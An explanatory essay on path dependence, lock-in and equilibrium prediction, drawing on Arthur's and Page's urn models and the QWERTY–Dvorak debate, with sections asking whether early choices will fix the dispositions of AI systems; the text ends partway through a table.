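# Path dependence and lock-in versus convergence to equilibrium: will early design choices fix the dispositions of AI systems?

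## Two ways to predict an outcome: from its history or from its equilibrium

A process is path dependent if its later outcomes depend on what happened earlier, including small or chance events. Economists and historians took up the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technologies and standards, such as the layout of typewriter keys, stay in use long after the circumstances that produced them have gone. The rival approach predicts an outcome from its equilibrium, the state in which the forces acting on a system balance and it stops changing. On this approach, early events matter little because competition or natural selection leads to the same outcome whatever happened first. The two approaches can give very different forecasts about artificial intelligence. A handful of companies are now choosing how obedient, honest or cooperative their AI systems will be, and those choices could persist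 through many generations of systems or disappear as soon as competition rewards something else.

### An island with no rule of the road

The economist W. Brian Arthur gives a simple example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Cars arrive on an island, all at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no built-in preference, so at first some keep left and some keep right. But each side gets safer and easier to use as more drivers choose it. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the drivers on the other side switch, and eventually everyone drives on the same side.

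Each side of the road has increasing returns because it becomes more valuable to the next driver as more drivers adopt it. On the island, these returns are a network effect, since they come from the benefit of doing what others do. Increasing returns can also come from learning. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved quickly once the early designs had spent time in the air, and such improvements help later buyers even if they have no need to match anyone else's choice.

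Suppose everyone on the island now drives on the right. A driver who moves to the left alone gains nothing and risks a head-on crash. A switching cost is what an adopter loses by leaving the option in use for another. When that cost keeps everyone where they are, the island is in lock-in. The option persists because each party would lose more by leaving it than by staying, whether or not it is the best one. Paying a few drivers a little to change sides would not end the lock-in.

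No one could have predicted the winning side, even with full knowledge of what the drivers wanted. A dog running into the road might have settled it, or the timing of some traffic lights. Arthur calls these "small events" and defines them as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge, so the definition doesn't require the world to be fundamentally random. He calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events almost surely lead to the same result, because the early events average away. The process on the island is not ergodic, and Arthur adds that it would be a mistake to explain the winning side afterwards by its superiority.

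### Forecasting without the history

Economists and biologists usually ignore this kind of history, and often they are right to. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik gives the example of a cup of coffee on her desk. The coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in an office at 70 degrees. She could instead start from the 170 degrees at which it arrived and trace the evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation that cooled it. That explanation includes more causes, but it may leave out that yesterday's cold tea ended at the same temperature. The shorter explanation covers every drink left in the room.

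An equilibrium prediction is the same kind of forecast, but based on payoffs or selection pressures instead of history. If those pressures favour a single outcome, history affects only how fast the system reaches it.

The textbook case in biology is the ratio of males to females. Suppose that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and die at the same rates, and that females have become rare. Parents who tend to have daughters leave more descendants, who inherit that tendency, so females become more common and the advantage shrinks. If males are rare, selection favors sons instead. This selection stops only when the two sexes are equally common among the adults who mate. Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, point out that a population which reaches this balance loses the evidence of how it got there. They leave open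 whether, and when, this selection shaped the human ratio. Any argument about path dependence faces the same difficulty, because the final state alone cannot establish whether history mattered.

Economists also had a professional reason to like such models. In a 1968 essay quoted in the blog post *Samuelson on economics as apologetics* (2012), Paul Samuelson recalled that as a young equilibrium theorist he naturally thought in terms of models that settle at the same position wherever they start. He and his fellow theorists hoped to exclude hysteresis, where an effect persists after its cause has gone, because it would take economics "out of the realm of science into the realm of genuine history".

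Knowing a system's equilibria isn't enough to predict its outcome when it has more than one. The coffee forecast works because the room has one temperature. The island has two equilibria, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right, and the drivers' payoffs don't favor either. Someone who knew those payoffs could predict that a mixture of the two wouldn't last, but not which side the drivers would settle on. Arthur compares the situation to a pencil balanced on its point. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to Arthur's much-cited 1989 article, the social scientist Scott Page credits him with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, when economists had taken this as the general rule.

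### What "history matters" can mean

Page has also complained that "path dependence" became a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and so stopped being useful. To make the term more precise, *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) works through a series of imaginary urns, each holding maroon and brown balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds or removes balls according to a rule. Each draw stands for an event, and the contents of the urn set the odds for the next one.

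Two urns each start with one maroon ball and one brown ball. In the first, every draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. A run of maroon draws therefore makes brown more likely, but the mixture always returns to half and half. Page calls this outcome dependence: the past affects what happens next. In the second urn, known as the Polya process, every draw adds a ball of the same colour. The mixture also settles down, but it can settle at any proportion, so one run might end near 80 percent maroon and another near 63. This is equilibrium dependence, a stronger property in which history affects the long-run outcome as well as the next step.

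Evidence for the weaker property is easy to find, but it doesn't establish the stronger one. Page's example is the settlement of the American West. Where people moved in 1849 affected which regions grew in 1852, but he suggests that people from Ohio would eventually have got there even without the gold strike in California.

He also thinks that claims of equilibrium dependence need strong justification. By the Ergodic Theorem, a standard result, a process has only one long-run pattern of outcomes if it has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, even if the route is improbable. Anyone who believes that history matters permanently has to name the condition that fails, or show that the effects of history would last so long that the long-run forecast is useless.

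Page also distinguishes processes in which the order of events matters from those in which only the totals do. If four draws from the Polya urn give three maroon balls and one brown, the urn then holds four maroon balls and two brown, whatever the order of the draws. The different orders are also equally likely. Three maroons and then a brown has a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20, and a brown followed by three maroons has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20. So the best-known model of path dependence depends only on totals, which Page calls "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". Jurors who announce their views in turn could fit either case, since each might attend only to how many have said guilty so far or also to who spoke first. Page builds another urn in which order matters, where the first draw fixes the colour of about half of all the balls ever added, the second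 about a quarter, and so on. He suspects that historians usually mean something closer to this by path dependence.

Early path dependence also differs from sensitivity to initial conditions, a term from chaos theory, though people confuse the two. In a chaotic system, chance plays no part. Two slightly different starting points lead to very different outcomes because each step magnifies the gap, but someone who could measure the start perfectly could calculate the end. In early path dependence, chance events after the start affect the outcome. Suppose someone draws from an urn holding two balls of different colours, returning the ball each time, until the same colour comes up three times in a row, and then permanently removes the other ball. Every run starts with an identical urn and the first few chance draws determine which ball stays, so no measurement of the start would help predict it.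 Early events often only make an outcome more likely. Courts that follow precedent, for example, give weight to early decisions but sometimes overturn them.

### Why increasing returns are not enough

Page argues that increasing returns and path dependence can each occur without the other, though writers on the subject tend to treat them as the same thing. He uses a separate urn model to demonstrate each case.

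To show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, Page starts with an urn holding one maroon ball and two brown. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, which raises the chance of maroon from one in three to two in five. A brown draw adds only brown balls, and it adds more of them the later it comes. Both colours have increasing returns, since drawing either one makes it more likely to be drawn next time, but brown's are so much stronger that it takes over the urn in practically every run. Page sees the early car market the same way. Steam, electric and petrol cars all got cheaper and better supported as they spread, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But electricity couldn't be carried in a can, and most Americans lived outside the cities, where the electric supply was. Page writes that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would probably win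 almost every time. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows how someone could defend equilibrium prediction even when increasing returns are obvious.

He uses an urn with balls of four colours to show that path dependence does not require increasing returns. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown work the same way. Drawing a colour makes that colour less likely next time, so there are no increasing returns. If we paint the red balls maroon and the green ones brown, the result is the Polya urn, which has many possible endings. Options that support one another can therefore create path dependence even if none of them supports itself.

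Page attributes path dependence to exclusion, the harm that one choice does to the prospects of another. He imagines five people, numbered one to five, and two makes of typewriter at $5 each. A machine is worth $2 times the person's number, plus $2 for every machine of that make already sold. Persons three, four and five will buy both makes straight away, and their purchases make both worthwhile for the other two. Everyone ends up owning one of each, whichever sold first, despite the strong network effect. But if each person can buy only one typewriter, or if every sale of one make lowers the value of the other, early sales can determine where the market ends up.

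Page concludes that exclusion is the true cause of path dependence in such markets and that increasing returns only exaggerate it. He disagrees with Arthur less than this suggests, because Arthur's technologies compete only if adopting one tends to displace the other, which already assumes exclusion. Still, it is useful to check in any new case whether the options can coexist.

### Accidental, arbitrary and inferior outcomes

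People often confuse three further ideas. An outcome is accidental if it would have been different had history run again. It is arbitrary if its own merits don't explain it. It is inferior if a better option existed.

The width of railway track illustrates the difference between an outcome being accidental, arbitrary and inferior. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson, the British engineer who built the first modern railways, had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Later lines copied the gauge of the lines they joined. The outcome looks accidental, since a different engineer might well have used a different gauge. It also looks arbitrary, because Stephenson continued an old practice rather than working out the best width for the new locomotives. Judging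 whether the gauge is inferior requires separate evidence. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, which is some evidence that it is, though a sizeable minority in the late nineteenth century wanted a narrower one.

Other cases separate the three properties more clearly. The island's rule of the road is accidental and arbitrary but not inferior, because the other side would have worked just as well. A country whose neighbours all drive on the right would probably do the same if history were rerun, so its rule is arbitrary but not much of an accident. An outcome can also be inferior without being accidental. If fishing fleets each take all they can, they will deplete the stock whichever boat sets out first. Economists have argued mostly about inferiority, and have sorted path dependence into degrees by whether anyone could have foreseen and avoided the worse result. Page cautions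 that a choice that looks poor in hindsight may have been the best one available to the people who made it.

### The dispositions of AI systems

An AI system's dispositions are stable tendencies in how it behaves, such as obedience, honesty or cooperativeness, and together they make up its character. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of an AI that manages a company's logistics and notices a pattern of orders suggesting that somebody is building a biological weapon. A system trained just to do its job does nothing, while another contacts the authorities. The two might be equally capable, and they would seem to behave the same way on an ordinary day.

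Companies make the language models behind such systems in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this teaches it to simulate many different characters, real and fictional. In post-training, the company shapes the model into an assistant. Usually the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and is then trained toward answers that people or other models rated better (preference optimization). Marks and his colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one of the simulated characters, whose traits largely explain how the assistant behaves, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Developers also have incomplete control over the result. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* admits that even the people who shape the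 assistant do not fully know who it is, because so much of its personality comes from associations in the pretraining text.

Early choices at these stages may fix the dispositions of later systems, or competition may push those systems toward whatever dispositions it rewards. MacAskill and Davidson take the second possibility seriously. AI companies face pressure to seek profit, user satisfaction, public approval and military power, and a disposition that drives away customers may not last. But they argue that several stable equilibria are possible, because companies would build what the public had come to expect. People used to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something shady, while people used to assistants that simply follow instructions may resent one that objects.

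Page's point about exclusion applies here too. If each company must choose one default character for everybody, one disposition displaces another and an early lead could matter. If users can pick the character they want, which MacAskill and Davidson also think possible, obedient and principled assistants could sell side by side, like the two makes of typewriter. In either case, the claim that needs testing is equilibrium dependence. Next year's assistants will almost certainly resemble this year's, which is compatible with both views. The disagreement is over whether two histories that began with different assistants would still differ once competition had time to work.

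## How increasing returns turn a small lead into a permanent one

Two histories that start differently will end differently if the feedback between adopters is strong enough and lasts long enough. For a long time economists had no way to calculate when that would happen. Arrow (1994) notes in *Foreword by Kenneth J. Arrow to Arthur's book* that Adam Smith put great weight on increasing returns, and that later English economists quietly dropped the idea because their theory of competition was only rigorous with constant returns. Alfred Marshall saw in the 1890s that if several firms each have increasing returns, one of them ends up with the market, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start".

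Arthur put the chance events into the model and worked out how often each option would win. He wrote this up as the 1983 working paper and, after six years of rejections, published it in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Economists were wary of the subject. In *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (Arthur, 1994), he recalls a 1987 lunch where one respected economist told him that increasing returns did not exist, and another added that if they did, "we couldn't allow them", because every small industry would ask for a subsidy.

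### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. No company owns either, so nobody sets a price or runs a promotion. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. They can't wait, and their choice is permanent. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. An observer knows everything about this market except the order in which the two types arrive, so that order represents the small events.

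| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The first term in each cell is what the adopter would get if nobody had gone before, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds. An R-agent does equally well from both technologies when a_R + r·n_A = b_R + r·n_B, which means that A's lead over B is

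n_A − n_B = (b_R − a_R)/r

This number is negative because R-agents abandon A only when it has fallen behind. The same calculation for S-agents gives (b_S − a_S)/s, which is positive.

Suppose that r and s are both 0.1. With no earlier adopters, an R-agent gets 12 from A and 8 from B, and an S-agent gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Anyone who is indifferent joins the leader. R-agents then switch to B once B is 40 ahead, and S-agents switch to A once A is 20 ahead. Between those points, each R-agent chooses A and raises its lead by one, and each S-agent chooses B and lowers A's lead by one. A's lead therefore follows a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall at each step. The points −40 and +20 are absorbing barriers. Once the lead reaches either one, both types choose the same technology, so every later adoption widens the gap.

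Let P(d) be the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next arrival takes the lead to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so P(d) is the average of P(d + 1) and P(d − 1), and P is therefore linear in d. It is 0 at d = −40 and 1 at d = +20, so P(d) = (d + 40)/60. At the start, d = 0, so A wins with probability 40/60 and B wins one time in three. The expected number of adoptions before lock-in, T(d), is one more than the average of T(d + 1) and T(d − 1). T is 0 at both barriers, so T(d) = (d + 40)(20 − d), which gives 800 adoptions from the start.

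With equal numbers of earlier adopters, A's payoff averages 10 across the two types, against 9 for B. A still loses a third of the time. When it does, each R-agent is 4 worse off than if A had won, and each S-agent is 2 better off. The odds depend on how strongly each type prefers its favourite. In general, A's chance of winning is s(a_R − b_R) divided by s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S).

Because the line is straight, each arrival before lock-in shifts A's chance by one part in sixty, whether it is the first or the seven-hundredth. The first few adopters therefore have no more individual influence than later ones who also arrive before lock-in. Their choices matter because the market is still open, whereas after lock-in nobody's choice makes any difference.

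Chance matters this much only when the two types are almost equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the calculation to unequal numbers, using the formula for a gambler with a biased coin. If q is the ratio of S-agents to R-agents, A's chance of winning in the example becomes (1 − q^40)/(1 − q^60). With 55 percent R-agents instead of 50, B's chance falls from one in three to about one in 3,000. With 55 percent S-agents, B wins about 98 percent of the time, although A is still better on average, by 9.8 to 9.1. The feedback is exactly as strong as before, but a rerun of history would now almost always produce the same winner, which in the second case is the worse technology. Page sees the victory of petrol cars in much the same way.

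### Constant and diminishing returns

If r and s are zero, earlier adoptions don't affect later choices and the barriers disappear. The lead still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions, the lead is usually about 100, which gives A about 49.5 or 50.5 percent of the market. The shares tend to one half each, regardless of the order in which people arrive.

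Diminishing returns limit the lead more tightly. Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, gives the example of Norwegian hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good sites run out, so it ends up sharing the energy market with petroleum. If r and s are set to −0.1 in the numerical example, R-agents switch to B when A gets more than 40 ahead, and S-agents switch to A when B gets more than 20 ahead. These reflecting barriers push the lead back instead of locking it in, so it shrinks toward zero as a fraction of a growing market.

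Technologies can also share a market because their users have different needs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could work with a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

### What the market loses

Arthur defines four properties that a market always has under diminishing returns and may lack under increasing returns.

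The first is efficiency, meaning that the market never passes up options that would have paid better than the ones people took. The simplest failure involves no chance events. Puffert reproduces a case from the 1989 article in which all adopters are alike. Technology A pays the first adopter 10, and its payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B pays only 4 at first but rises by 3. Each adopter sensibly chooses the technology that pays more at the time, so the first picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never gets started. Yet B would have matched A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have paid 31 where A pays 19. The first 100 adopters get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 from B.

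Flexibility means that a small change in payoffs can always affect later choices. In the example with two types, a subsidy of 1 to everyone who takes A moves the barriers to −50 and +10. If a government offers it from the beginning, A's chance of winning rises from 67 to 83 percent. If the government waits until B is 100 ahead, the same subsidy does nothing, because an R-agent would by then need more than 6 to choose A, and that amount rises by 0.1 with each new adopter of B. Arthur concludes that the timing of a policy is crucial under increasing returns. He also thinks a government would find it very hard to keep two such technologies in balance, as it might want to do with road and rail, because a subsidy large enough to revive the loser may drive out the winner.

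A market is predictable if an observer can forecast its shares in advance, with the forecast getting steadily closer to the actual shares. In the example, an observer who knows every payoff can say that A has a two-in-three chance of taking the whole market. But A's share will approach either 0 or 100 percent, and no single forecast can approach both, so the market is unpredictable.

The last property is ergodicity. In an ergodic market, history would be, in Arthur's phrase, a "mere carrier" of an inevitable result. In a non-ergodic market, the order in which people arrive can change the result. Suppose that 20 R-agents arrive, followed by 40 S-agents. The R-agents put A 20 ahead and the S-agents then choose it too, so all 60 end up with A. If the same 60 people arrive in the reverse order, they all end up with B. The 1989 article, in a passage quoted in Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing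 Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009), compares the non-ergodic case to the founder effect in genetics, where the chance make-up of a small founding group affects the whole population descended from it.

### What expectations add

Adopters in this model look only at the past. But someone choosing between rival standards also cares how many people will use each one later, so they must guess what others will choose. Arthur finds that rational expectations about those choices can make lock-in worse. The working paper had already suggested that this is because a belief about which standard will prevail can become self-fulfilling, even if it had little basis at first.

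On the payoffs alone, an S-agent who arrives when A is 14 ahead should still choose B. But she can work out that A already has a 90 percent chance of winning, and if she wants to choose what everyone else will end up choosing, she joins A. If this reasoning leads both types to abandon their preferred option at half the previous lead, the barriers move in to −20 and +10 and the expected wait falls from 800 adoptions to 200, while B's chance of winning remains one in three.

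Earlier lock-in does more damage when nobody knows at the outset which technology is better, since people learn about a technology by using it. *Backing the Wrong Horse* shows that, with increasing returns, even a central authority that makes all the choices reaches a time after which it knows it will use only one technology. In simulations, stronger learning effects brought that time forward and made an inferior winner more likely. In Arthur's example, by contrast, doubling r and s halves the distance to both barriers but doesn't change either technology's odds of winning. The results seem to differ because an authority that settles early has had less chance to learn about the technology it is giving up.

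### Urns that can end anywhere, and urns that can't

Adopters often respond more to an option's market share than to the size of its lead, and urn models suit this case. An urn function, f(x), gives the chance that the next ball is maroon when the share of maroon balls is x.

In the Polya urn, f(x) = x, so on average the next draw leaves the share unchanged. Each new ball also moves the share less than the one before, which is why the share can settle anywhere. Three maroon draws and one brown can come in four orders, each with a chance of 1/20, for a total of 1/5. The chances of getting zero, one, two or four maroon draws are also 1/5 each, and all possible counts are equally likely after any number of draws. In the long run, every final share is equally likely.

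Arthur heard of the Polya urn in 1981 from the biologist Joel Cohen and soon realised that it was a very special case. He wanted a more general model, in which the next adopter's choice could depend on market shares in any way. In such a model, the urn function f(x) is the probability that the next ball added has a given colour when that colour's share is x. With n balls in the urn, the expected change in the share is (f(x) − x)/(n + 1), so the share should tend to rise where f(x) is above x and fall where it is below. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) show in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* that such systems converge to the stable fixed points of the urn function. A fixed point is a share at which f(x) = x. It is stable if f(x) is above x just to the left of it and below x just to the right, so that the share tends to return after a small departure. Franchini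 (2025) records in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that two other groups of mathematicians had found the theorem for two colours by 1980.

Suppose that each new customer asks three earlier ones which product they bought and copies the majority. If a product has share x, the next customer chooses it with probability f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. At a share of 60 percent, that probability is about 65 percent, so the lead tends to grow. The middle point is therefore unstable, and one product eventually takes the whole market. Chance matters more when there are few customers. A 60 percent share among five customers can easily slip below half, but among 5,000 it is almost certain to grow into a monopoly.

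Now suppose that customers follow the majority only nine times in ten and otherwise side with the minority, perhaps because they don't fully trust what they hear. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, use this model to argue that imperfect information can keep both technologies in the market. The stable shares in this case are about 85 and 15 percent, and which technology gets the larger share depends on history. Solving f(x) = x for samples of three shows that two such outcomes exist only if customers follow the majority more than five times in six, not more than half the time, as Dosi and colleagues state. Below that level the only equilibrium is an even split, and an early lead fades even though popularity still attracts customers.

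The Polya urn corresponds to customers who ask one earlier customer and always copy the answer. If they instead choose the other product one time in a hundred, market shares always converge to one half, so strictly speaking history no longer matters. But the distance from one half shrinks only as n to the power −0.02, where n is the number of customers, so halving it takes about a million billion times as many customers. A forecast of equal shares would therefore be useless in any market that could exist, even though it is correct in the limit.

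### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur's r and s can stand for several mechanisms, some of which last longer than others. In learning by using, early buyers reveal a technology's faults and possibilities, and its makers use those lessons to improve later versions. Producers may learn too, which lowers their costs. Arthur notes that adoption may make an improvement more likely without guaranteeing it, in which case luck in research becomes another of the small events. If rivals can copy the improvements, the leader loses its advantage.

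Network effects come directly from other users, and Shy (2010) counts the users of any compatible technology among them. If users of A and B can deal with one another freely, both technologies get the same bonus, r(n_A + n_B), and neither gains from a lead. R-agents then stay with A and S-agents with B, as under constant returns.

Complementary products reinforce a lead less directly. Keilbach, in *Network Externalities and Path Dependent Consumer Preferences*, attributes network effects in high technology to the link between a product's market and the market for its complements. Arthur (1996), in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, gives the example of DOS, Microsoft's early operating system for personal computers. As more people used DOS, software companies wrote more programs for it, which brought in more users. Railway track and wheels are also complements. They wear out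 at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use, so a gauge can outlast all the equipment first built to it.

Expectations add to all of these effects, and sometimes there is little else favouring one option over another. Some fifteenth-century clocks, including the one in Florence cathedral, had hands that ran anticlockwise. That convention died out after about 1550, though neither direction is better for telling the time.

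### How much rests on the assumptions

The model puts no limit on the returns to adoption. If each technology instead stopped improving after 15 adoptions, a lead could add at most 1.5. That isn't enough to overcome even the S-agents' preference of 2, so nobody would ever switch and the market would stay divided. Arthur accepts that technologies can share a market once learning is exhausted. More generally, the barriers may move apart as the market grows, and a random lead may never reach them because it grows only with about the square root of the number of adoptions. People with unusually strong tastes also sustain variety, provided that the returns have a limit.

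The absence of an owner is more disputed. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that someone who owned the better technology would have a strong incentive to promote it. In the case where B's payoff starts at 4, against 10 for A, but rises faster, B's owner could pay the first adopter 6 to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 adopters and 63 in subsidies, B would match A's opening payoff without help. Leaving aside interest and production costs, the owner could recover the 63 from the next 21 adopters by charging for B's growing advantage.

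This rescue works only if the owner knows that B will overtake A and investors or customers believe it. Puffert replies that the usual examples of path dependence involve new products whose future payoffs nobody could foresee. Paul David, the economic historian who developed the idea alongside Arthur, had similarly argued that a market may lock in before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that an outcome nobody could have improved on, given the costs and what people knew, isn't inefficient in any useful sense. The two sides then agree on much of what happens in the model but disagree about whether to call it inefficient. Because a choice made in ignorance can persist as long as a foolish one, the label makes little difference to whether history matters.

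Owners can also weaken lock-in without meaning to. Dosi and colleagues model firms that cut their prices until they reach a certain market share, then raise them to profit from their position. A leader that raises its price makes its rival more attractive, which can keep the leader from taking the whole market.

The dispositions of AI systems fall between the two cases. Each company owns its assistant and can sell it below cost, but nobody owns a disposition such as honesty or obedience. A company that spent heavily on getting the public used to a principled assistant would share the benefit with any rival that could train a similar one, so it has less reason to invest than the owner of technology B.

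Finally, Arthur's adopters never switch, and his totals include everyone who has ever adopted. If adopters could switch, many users of the losing technology would move to the winner and widen its lead, but a large group could also move to a rival together. Counting past adopters makes sense for learning, because knowledge outlasts the machine that produced it, but in a network only current users add value. If a market has 1,000 users at any one time and each adds 0.1 to the payoff, the incumbent's advantage can't exceed 100. A newcomer that is better by more than 100 could then win users over one at a time. In Arthur's model the advantage keeps growing, and a rival that arrives late enough can't win however good it is.

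## Whether markets have locked in inferior standards

In Arthur's model, a better technology that arrives late can lose permanently. Economists have debated whether this has ever happened in a real market, mostly using the example of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985) started the debate with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. QWERTY is the ordinary keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row.

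### How QWERTY became the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. If a typist struck two keys in quick succession, the metal bars that carried the letters could clash and jam. The bars hit the paper from underneath, so until she lifted the carriage she might not notice that a stuck bar was printing the same letter repeatedly. Sholes started from alphabetical order and spent six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman type TYPE WRITER using that row alone. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, calculates that about one in 5,000 random layouts would put all seven of those letters in the top row, so the placement was probably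 deliberate.

QWERTY's early lead was small. Remington's typewriter cost $125, the business nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals then brought out typewriters without typebars, which did not need the QWERTY layout. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, has the letters to write over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

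David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Teachers adapted it to Remington's layout from the start, and David argues that three conditions then locked the layout in.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to match. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists knew its layout, and a typist's training was worth more if employers owned machines with that layout. Nobody could choose for both sides, because employers bought the machines but typists owned the skill, and few firms would pay for training that an employee could take to a competitor.

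The second condition is economies of scale. Each QWERTY machine sold made QWERTY more worthwhile to learn, and each typist who learned it made the machines more useful, so the cost of using the whole system fell as it spread.

Finally, the investment in a layout was close to irreversible for typists, who could not easily unlearn it, but not for manufacturers, who could by then fit almost any layout cheaply. A manufacturer who wanted more customers therefore did better to fit the layout typists already knew than to wait for them to learn a different one.

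This explanation doesn't depend on QWERTY being a bad layout. To argue that it was, David compared it with the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. Enthusiasts of the Dvorak layout had long held most of the world's speed-typing records, and Apple advertised that it would make people 20 to 40 percent faster. David's strongest evidence came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which he said showed that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

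### What the typing tests found

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They retold the story in Reason magazine in *Typing Errors* (1996), including their search for the Navy report, which several libraries could not find. A copy eventually turned up at Dvorak International. They compared the Navy report with later tests, in which Dvorak had done much less well.

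| Test | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Typists given more QWERTY training |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | From 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours | 28 percent faster, from 29 words a minute |
| General Services Administration, 1950s | Well over 100 hours to regain their old speed | Then improved faster than the Dvorak group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours | No comparison group |
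| Oregon State University, 1978 | At most 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours | No comparison group |

The Navy's comparison was unfair to QWERTY. Its staff measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last. For the QWERTY group, they used the averages of the first four tests and the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also left out how the Navy chose either group. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. The allegation that he ran the experiment himself comes from Earle Strong, who conducted the General Services Administration's test, so each man was connected to one of the conflicting results.

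Strong's test had the better design, because he matched the two groups for skill and trained them in parallel. It is useful for deciding whether an employer should retrain its current typists, but much less so for deciding which layout a beginner should learn. The test is good evidence against the ten-day claim. But David's third condition requires high retraining costs, so the test also supports lock-in, in the sense that a QWERTY typist is worse off switching than staying.

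Estimates of Dvorak's advantage for people who already know it are modest. Kay quotes three figures from Liebowitz and Margolis's own 1990 article, of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, and Puffert reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. Liebowitz and Margolis regard differences of a few percent as no clear advantage. Kay answers that a layout with even a 2.3 percent advantage should win in a market without barriers, since competition works through small margins. Computers have removed one barrier by letting anyone switch layouts in software, but the effort of relearning, which was always the larger barrier, remains.

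### Whether QWERTY won by accident

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular account of how QWERTY won. Popular histories credit a contest in Cincinnati in 1888, where Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, beat a hunt-and-peck typist who used a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and his companion typed 129 blindfolded.

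That refutes the popular story, but Puffert points out that David's argument depended on who taught touch typing, and for which machines. Liebowitz and Margolis say that rival manufacturers could have trained typists and supplied them along with the machines. They show that manufacturers still ran placement services for typists in 1923, but not that manufacturers trained typists in the years when QWERTY pulled ahead. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether QWERTY won because typists had been trained on it or because it was a good layout.

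QWERTY was a good layout for the original Remington. The keys worked typebars arranged in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that Sholes had put letters side by side in this circle only if they rarely follow each other in English. H and N are both common, for instance, but few words have them next to each other. Kay also counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* would have used neighbouring bars in succession, and found that it happens once in about 860 words with QWERTY, once in 14 with an alphabetical layout, and once in 27 with Dvorak. Stephen Margolis suggested trying the same method on French and German, and Kay concluded that the continental variants, such as the French AZERTY, were similarly efficient adaptations to their own languages.

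Kay therefore attributes QWERTY's success to technical merit rather than accident, although he treated much the same evidence as support for David and Arthur in his earlier paper. The two conclusions are compatible because the layout was an excellent solution to a problem that lasted a few decades, and it has remained in use for about a century since that problem disappeared.

### Harmless, unforeseeable and avoidable losses

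Even if Dvorak is better, it matters whether anyone could have done something to get it adopted. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis use this distinction to sort path dependence into three degrees, which they illustrate with three imaginary versions of the contest between the home video formats VHS and Betamax.

| Degree | Meaning | Imaginary version of the video contest |
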